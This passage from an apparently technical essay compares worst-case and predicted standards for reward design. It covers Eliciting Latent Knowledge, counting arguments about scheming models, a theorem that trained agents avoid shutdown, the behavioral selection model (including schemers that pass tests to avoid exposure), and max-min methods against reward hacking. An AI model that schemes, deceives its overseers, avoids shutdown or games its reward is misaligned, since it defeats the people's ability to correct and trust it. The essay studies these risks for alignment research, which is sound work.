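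A model that has the tool may not use it. In a two-player game where the best strategy is to randomise, Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of decisions when the prizes were balanced, but in only 7% after Foster raised one of them. Four of the six models remained exploitable even with the tool. Foster did not train any of them to play, so a model trained on the classifier game might do better. The starting model may matter too. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), a Llama 3.1 base model produced number sequences much closer to random than versions with further training did.

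Some related work would randomise over trained models instead of answers. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a project on a training algorithm whose results should follow a known probability distribution. That would help a designer predict which maximiser training delivers, but a harmful model drawn from the distribution could still do harm on every query.

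One of the post's authors has described a result that would be convincing for the classifier game. Researchers would first train a model to imitate code with vulnerabilities, then train it on the game. The rate of vulnerable code would have to return to its original level, after a number of training steps roughly proportional to the number of bad examples. If the model originally wrote vulnerable code 2% of the time, this standard is much stricter than the theoretical guarantee, which would still allow 50%.

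## Deciding whether the worst maximiser should set the standard

The value of a guarantee of secure code half the time depends on whether the designer should plan for the worst policy training could return or the one it will probably return.

The strictest standard requires every near-maximiser to be acceptable. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the learner can represent, $R(\pi)$ the designed return in training, $R^*$ its maximum, and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of policies the designer would accept. The reward is safe at tolerance $\epsilon$ if

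$$\{\pi\in\Pi : R(\pi)\ge R^*-\epsilon\}\subseteq\mathcal{A}.$$

Return is measured in training, but acceptability depends on behaviour in deployment, so a policy can fail because of what it does in cases that training never included. If "acceptable" means a payoff of at least $c$, the criterion is equivalent to $\mathrm{Pess}_\epsilon\ge c$, with the designer's payoff measured in deployment.

### What the criterion has in its favour

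With the worst-case criterion, the designer doesn't need a theory of how the optimiser chooses among policies. The verdict is the same for any algorithm, including those not yet invented, that gets within $\epsilon$ of the maximum and chooses from the same set $\Pi$. It therefore applies to all four algorithms in the three-answer example, even though they ended at different policies. A larger network can still change the verdict, because it adds policies to $\Pi$.

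The criterion also covers a model that understands its training and has a hidden objective. Such a model could choose whichever high-reward behaviour served that objective, so what ordinary training tends to produce would be a poor guide to what the model would do.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has built a research method on similar reasoning. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) looks for training algorithms for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment. He calls this a much higher bar than working in practice, and perhaps an impossible one, but thinks it might be easier to work towards because thinking of one way an algorithm could fail often takes less time than finding out how it behaves, and the failure can be a simple or extreme toy case. The story must be consistent with everything he knows about the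 world, so this worst case is a little milder than the worst policy in $\Pi$.

### Two reporters with the same training score

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses the best-known problem to come from this method. An AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. A second network, the reporter, reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer, and reward it when its answers match theirs.

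An honest reporter translates what the AI knows. A different reporter says what a person watching the camera feed would believe. The two give the same answers throughout training. If a thief later takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the honest reporter answers that the diamond is gone, and the other answers that it is still there.

More labels of the same kind do not break the tie, because people cannot correctly label the cases that fool them. If people are confidently wrong in 1% of training cases, the honest reporter scores 99% and the reporter that predicts human beliefs scores 100%. At any tolerance below 0.01, the honest reporter is then no longer a near-maximiser, so the reward fails on its optimistic value too.

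For each proposed way of training the reporter, Christiano and colleagues looked for a conceivable situation in which training would still produce the bad reporter, and counted one such situation as a failure, whether or not it was likely. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a more recent plan, which is to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is low enough. The estimator has to be adversarially robust, meaning that a model cannot get a low estimate while remaining dangerous. This amounts to adding the missing distinction between safe and dangerous models to the objective, and it works only if someone can build such an estimator.

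### Why it may reject every usable reward

If the learner is flexible enough, the worst maximiser is almost always terrible. Changing what a maximiser does in situations that never occur in training doesn't change its return, so the altered policy is also a maximiser if $\Pi$ contains it. Unless training covers everything that can happen in deployment, a designer who judges rewards by their worst maximiser will therefore reject every reward, however carefully written.

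Rare situations that do occur in training cause a similar problem. Suppose the reward subtracts $K$ for a harmful act. A policy that commits the act in a fraction $q$ of training cases, with no other effect on its reward, loses $qK$ on average. To exclude every such policy with $q$ above one in a million at $\epsilon=0.001$, the designer needs a penalty of at least 1,000, in a task where an ordinary success might earn 1.

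Bad maximisers exist in practice as well as in theory. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained classifiers to do well on the training data and badly on other data. These networks were nearly perfect in training but scored below 53% on the test set, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training found a network that also fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored 98.5% on the test set. Many of the bad networks were close to this one in parameter space.

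The experiment supports both sides. The training objective doesn't guarantee good test performance, but a designer who rejected it for that reason would have given up a classifier that works. An advocate of the criterion can reply by shrinking $\Pi$, for example to policies close to a trusted model, or by covering more cases in training. Both have drawbacks, as does adding a margin to the reward, and the general problem of making every near-optimal policy admissible is NP-hard. If none of these options is practical, the designer has to make some claim about which maximisers training favours.

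### Counting the goals that fit the training data

One approach is to count the internal objectives that would lead to the same good performance in training. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) that there can be many. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examined what follows if some of them would make the model a schemer, meaning that it behaves well in training in order to gain power later.

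According to the "strict" counting argument, a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since performing well in training serves nearly all of them. More schemers than non-schemers would therefore fit the training data, so training would probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a weaker, "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, and the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

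Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. Researchers trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. There are 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the training problems is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}.$$

Almost all of these functions are useless on new problems. One picked at random would get about 5,000 of the remaining 100 million right. If the strict argument were right, the trained network should be about as bad, yet it generalised to problems it had not seen. Belrose and Pope conclude that training is very different from picking evenly among the functions that fit.

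They trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability if there is no reason to favour one. The resulting probabilities depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. Picking two random endpoints gives 1/3, picking a random point along a radius gives 1/2, and picking a random midpoint inside the circle gives 1/4. Choosing "at random" among twenty grid routes raised the same difficulty.

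### What the replies rescue

Hubinger and others replied that the parody should count parameter settings instead of functions, because training adjusts a network's parameters and many settings can produce the same function. If each network were a 20-bit program, a rule that takes 8 bits to specify would leave 12 bits free, so 4,096 programs would implement it. Only 32 programs would implement a rule that takes 15 bits. Counting programs therefore favours simple rules, and it correctly predicts that networks will learn addition instead of memorising 992 sums.

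Giving simple rules more weight repairs the mathematics but changes the argument. The conclusion no longer follows from the number of possible goals alone, and someone has to show that a schemer is simple in the relevant sense. One participant in the discussion of the essay asked what the counting still added to the argument. Another answered that "pursue some goal or other" may be simpler to specify than "be helpful", and that a capable enough schemer would fit the training data whatever its goal. Hubinger accepts that nobody understands the parameters of neural networks well enough to do the count properly.

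Carlsmith answered that evidence against one counting argument is only weak evidence against another. Suppose Bob ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who didn't know Bob's tastes might reasonably put a high probability on a Chinese meal. Learning that Bob went golfing the week before, in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses, would help little compared with evidence about his taste in food. Similarly, Carlsmith would give counting arguments much less attention if someone could show directly that training disfavours schemers.

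That kind of evidence is mixed. Belrose and Pope argue that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour in response to a subtle sign that nobody is watching. But Dubiński and colleagues' fine-tuned models did change their behaviour in response to small cues, such as a request to reply as a Python string. Those models weren't scheming, but they show that training can produce the sharp change in behaviour that scheming requires. The evidence from CoinRun is mixed too. Ordinary training produced the wrong rule, but moving the coin in a few training levels was enough to produce roughly the right one, even though a vast number of stranger rules would also have fitted those levels.

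Belrose and Pope put the probability that future AI systems will start scheming without being designed to at 0.1% or less. Their parody refutes the strict argument, but it doesn't support a number that low, because it shows only that bad maximisers can be numerous without being likely. In an analogy from the discussion of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time. Someone who knew only the count would be badly wrong about legs, and would need to know how selection works to do better.

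None of this directly affects the worst-case criterion, because a single harmful maximiser violates it however many others there are. Counting arguments matter to a designer who wants to show that training probably will return a given policy, rather than only that it could.

### Random goals and selected motivations

Krakovna and Kramar turn a version of the counting argument into a theorem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They define the training-compatible goal set as all the goals consistent with the rewards seen in training, and assume that the trained agent ends up with one of these goals at random. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can choose whether to shut down.

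Suppose that shutting down leads to one outcome and staying on lets the agent reach any of nine others. None of the ten occurred in training, so the training rewards don't determine how the agent's goal values them. If the goal assigns each outcome an independent random value from the same distribution, shutdown is the best of the ten only 10% of the time. This percentage depends on the assumed distribution of goals. If the goal instead assigns one random value to "off" and one to "on", shutdown is best 50% of the time, and if training tends to produce agents that shut down when told to, the figure could be close to 100%.

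*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen, 2025) tries to replace the random draw with an account of what training favours. It treats a motivation as a pattern inside the model that pushes it towards certain actions. A motivation gains influence if its resulting actions cause training to reinforce it. Several very different motivations do equally well by this measure. A model might want reward itself, or something close to it. It might be a schemer that wants deployment as a route to long-term power. Or it might have a patchwork of narrower drives, such as passing tests and scoring well with the reward model, that together produce the highest reward.

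These motivations can produce identical behaviour in training and very different behaviour afterwards. Mallen therefore adds "implicit priors", which cover everything else that affects how likely a motivation is. Simplicity may favour a single general motive, while speed may favour a patchwork, because a model with a habit doesn't need to reason from a distant goal to the next action. The text that a model imitates in pretraining matters too. If two motivations earn the same reward, these priors determine their relative odds under selection, much as natural policy gradient preserves the starting ratio between tied answers.

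A model with the motivation the developer wants may not maximise the reward. If disobeying an instruction sometimes earns more, a model that always obeys falls short of the maximum. Training can still produce such a model, because training rarely reaches the maximum and current models often never discover the exploits that would earn the most. A small shortfall can therefore help the designer, whereas under the worst-case criterion, allowing a larger shortfall $\epsilon$ can only make things worse.

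The model also suggests tests. For example, developers could credibly offer a high reward for an obviously harmful act. An AI that seeks reward on the task would accept and be exposed, but a schemer that seeks deployment would refuse. Developers who repeatedly test AIs and discard those that fail can therefore end up with either a good AI or a careful schemer.

So far the model gives lists of considerations more than probabilities. Mallen's follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), says that the original left out how an AI's motivations change as it reflects on them, which might be the main cause of the motivations it ends up with. A rival account from Anthropic, the persona selection model, compares a language model to an author who can write many characters, one of whom is the assistant that users talk to. If that is right, the relevant priors are over characters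 from the training text, and most of the strange policies in $\Pi$ hardly matter.

### A different worst case, over what the designer wants

So far the designer's objective has been fixed and the learner's choice uncertain. Another kind of worst-case analysis fixes the policy and treats the objective as uncertain:

$$\max_x\ \min_{\pi\in\Pi^*(x)} F(\pi)\qquad\text{versus}\qquad \max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} J(\pi,r).$$

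On the left, an adversary picks the maximiser, and $F$ is the designer's known payoff. On the right, the adversary picks the true reward from a set $\mathcal{R}$, and the learner tries to find a policy that does well under every reward in that set. $J$ is the expected return multiplied by $1-\gamma$.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, develop the version on the right. Their designer has a proxy reward, a trusted reference policy, and an estimate $\rho$ of the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. (They write $r$ for this correlation.) Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and call the rescaled proxy $P$. Every true reward with the right correlation then has the form

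$$\rho P+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with $P$ under the reference policy. The designer knows nothing else about $Z$, so the adversary chooses it. The worst choice gives the policy a return of

$$\rho\, e_\pi-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})-e_\pi^2}.$$

Here $e_\pi$ is the policy's average of $P$, and $\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})=\sum(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\text{ref}})^2/\mu_{\text{ref}}$ measures how far the policy's occupancy measure, rescaled to sum to 1, is from the reference policy's. Subtracting $e_\pi^2$ removes the part of this difference that the proxy accounts for, and the adversary penalises the policy for the rest.

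In the earlier coding example, 18% of the base model's programs pass the tests and are secure, 2% pass but have a security hole, and 80% fail. If the designer wants secure programs that pass, the correlation between passing and the true reward is about 0.94. The table uses the base model as the reference policy and gives the worst case in standard deviations of the true reward.

| Policy | Secure programs | Worst case over true rewards |
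|---|---|---|
| always a passing program with a hole | 0% | −0.47 |
| always a secure passing program | 100% | 1.61 |
| filtered model | 90% | 1.87 |

All three policies pass every test, so they tie on the tests alone, and the pessimistic value is 0. The max-min objective breaks the tie by ranking the filtered model first. It ranks the perfectly secure policy lower because the designer has given no evidence that security is what matters, and some rewards in the set are higher for programs with security holes. For a pass/fail proxy and a one-step task, the filtered model is the best policy at every correlation strictly between 0 and 1.

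Near-ties in this objective do less harm than near-ties in an ordinary reward. Liu and colleagues prove that the objective is a lower bound on how much the policy improves on the reference policy under the true reward, in the same units. A learner that stops within $\epsilon$ of the best possible bound therefore loses at most $\epsilon$ of the guarantee, whichever near-maximiser it returns. The theorem holds only if the assumed correlation is right and the policy takes only actions the reference policy sometimes takes, because the correlation gives no information about other actions.

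### How the max-min method performed

Liu and colleagues tested the method on five tasks with known flaws in the proxy. In the traffic task, the proxy rewards speed, while the true reward concerns commuting time. In the pandemic task, the proxy omits political consequences. In the blood glucose task, it is the patient's expected cost, and in the tomato-watering task, it includes a bonus for standing at a sprinkler. In the language-model task, a reward model with 70 million parameters serves as the proxy for one with 8 billion. The main baseline was occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), an earlier method that maximises the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy.

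| Task | True reward, ORPO / max-min | Worst-case return, ORPO / max-min |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 / 12.7 | −19,600 / −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.04 / 1.25 | −5,310,000 / −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 / 6,300 | −27.5 / −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.28 / 4.56 | −1.51 / −1.37 |
| Language model | 8.30 / 5.38 | −1.84 / −0.10 |

The max-min method had the better worst case in every task, often by a huge factor, but ORPO earned more true reward in three of the five. The pandemic task shows the max-min method's benefit most clearly. ORPO ended up worse there than the reference policy it started from, which scores 0 on this scale, while the max-min method did not.

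The reference policy's worst case is also 0, since it doesn't depart from itself. All the worst-case returns in the table are negative, so by this standard the designer would have done better to keep the reference policy. The max-min value is therefore at least 0, and training fell well short of it. These figures also exclude runs that visited states and actions the reference policy never did.

In the tomato task, a version of ORPO with a better estimate of the departure from the reference policy had a worst case of −1.09, which was better than the max-min method's. The max-min policy spent less time on unfamiliar states and actions, but it would have the better worst case only if these could be worth less than about −13,500 each.

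Narrowing the set of possible rewards gave better guarantees. If the true reward must be a weighted sum of known features, a linear version of the method reaches worst-case returns of 0.20 in the traffic task and 0.65 in the pandemic task, both better than the reference policy. But these returns are calculated with the proxy's features, and they fall to −0.12 and −0.17 with the true reward's features.

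The designer must also choose the correlation. Liu and colleagues tried several values and chose 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose because these gave the best worst-case returns. The traffic policy trained at 0.3 has a worst-case return of −22 if the correlation is actually 0.9, and −2,795 if it is 0.1.

### Four standards compared

Suppose four distinct programs pass the tests, two secure and two with a security hole, and that when the base model writes one of the four, it is secure 90% of the time. The designer could expect anywhere from none to all of the trained model's programs to be secure, depending on which maximiser sets the standard.

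| Standard | Secure programs | What the designer must assume | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 100% | The learner breaks ties in the designer's favour | One model that reaches the maximum and writes insecure code |
| Predicted case | 90%, if training keeps the base model's proportions | A correct theory of this algorithm, starting policy and network | Repeated training runs that end with other proportions |
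| Average case | 50%, for an even choice among the four | A justified probability for each maximiser | Repeated runs whose frequencies don't match those probabilities |
| Worst case | 0% | The learner gets within $\epsilon$ of the maximum, and $\Pi$ includes every policy it could return | A policy outside $\Pi$, or one that stops further from the maximum and does worse |

The predicted case is the easiest to improve, because each training run tests the prediction. For example, the experiments on variety in language models mostly counted against the filtered model. The average case is harder to defend. If its frequencies match those that training produces, it is in effect a prediction. Before anyone has trained a model, the designer has no better reason to weight all programs equally than to weight all goals equally.

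A reward fails the worst-case criterion if any policy that maximises it is bad, even if training never produces that policy. Goldstein and colleagues' bad classifiers would therefore count against the training objective even if ordinary training never produced one. Whether that is a reason to reject the objective depends on how much harm a failure would do. A designer who can find and fix insecure programs later loses little by relying on a well-tested prediction of what training will produce. If one insecure program could do irreparable damage, a prediction that 90% of programs will be secure isn't good enough, and neither is 99.9% if the model writes thousands of them.

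A designer can also take the worst case over only the maximisers that the evidence hasn't ruled out, as in the three-answer example with an uncertain starting policy. If the evidence suggests that at least 80% of programs will be secure, a single run in which only 70% are secure would refute that claim, so it is easy to test. But the claim holds only for the algorithms and starting models behind the evidence, and it assumes that the learner wasn't choosing its behaviour to look good in the runs that produced that evidence.
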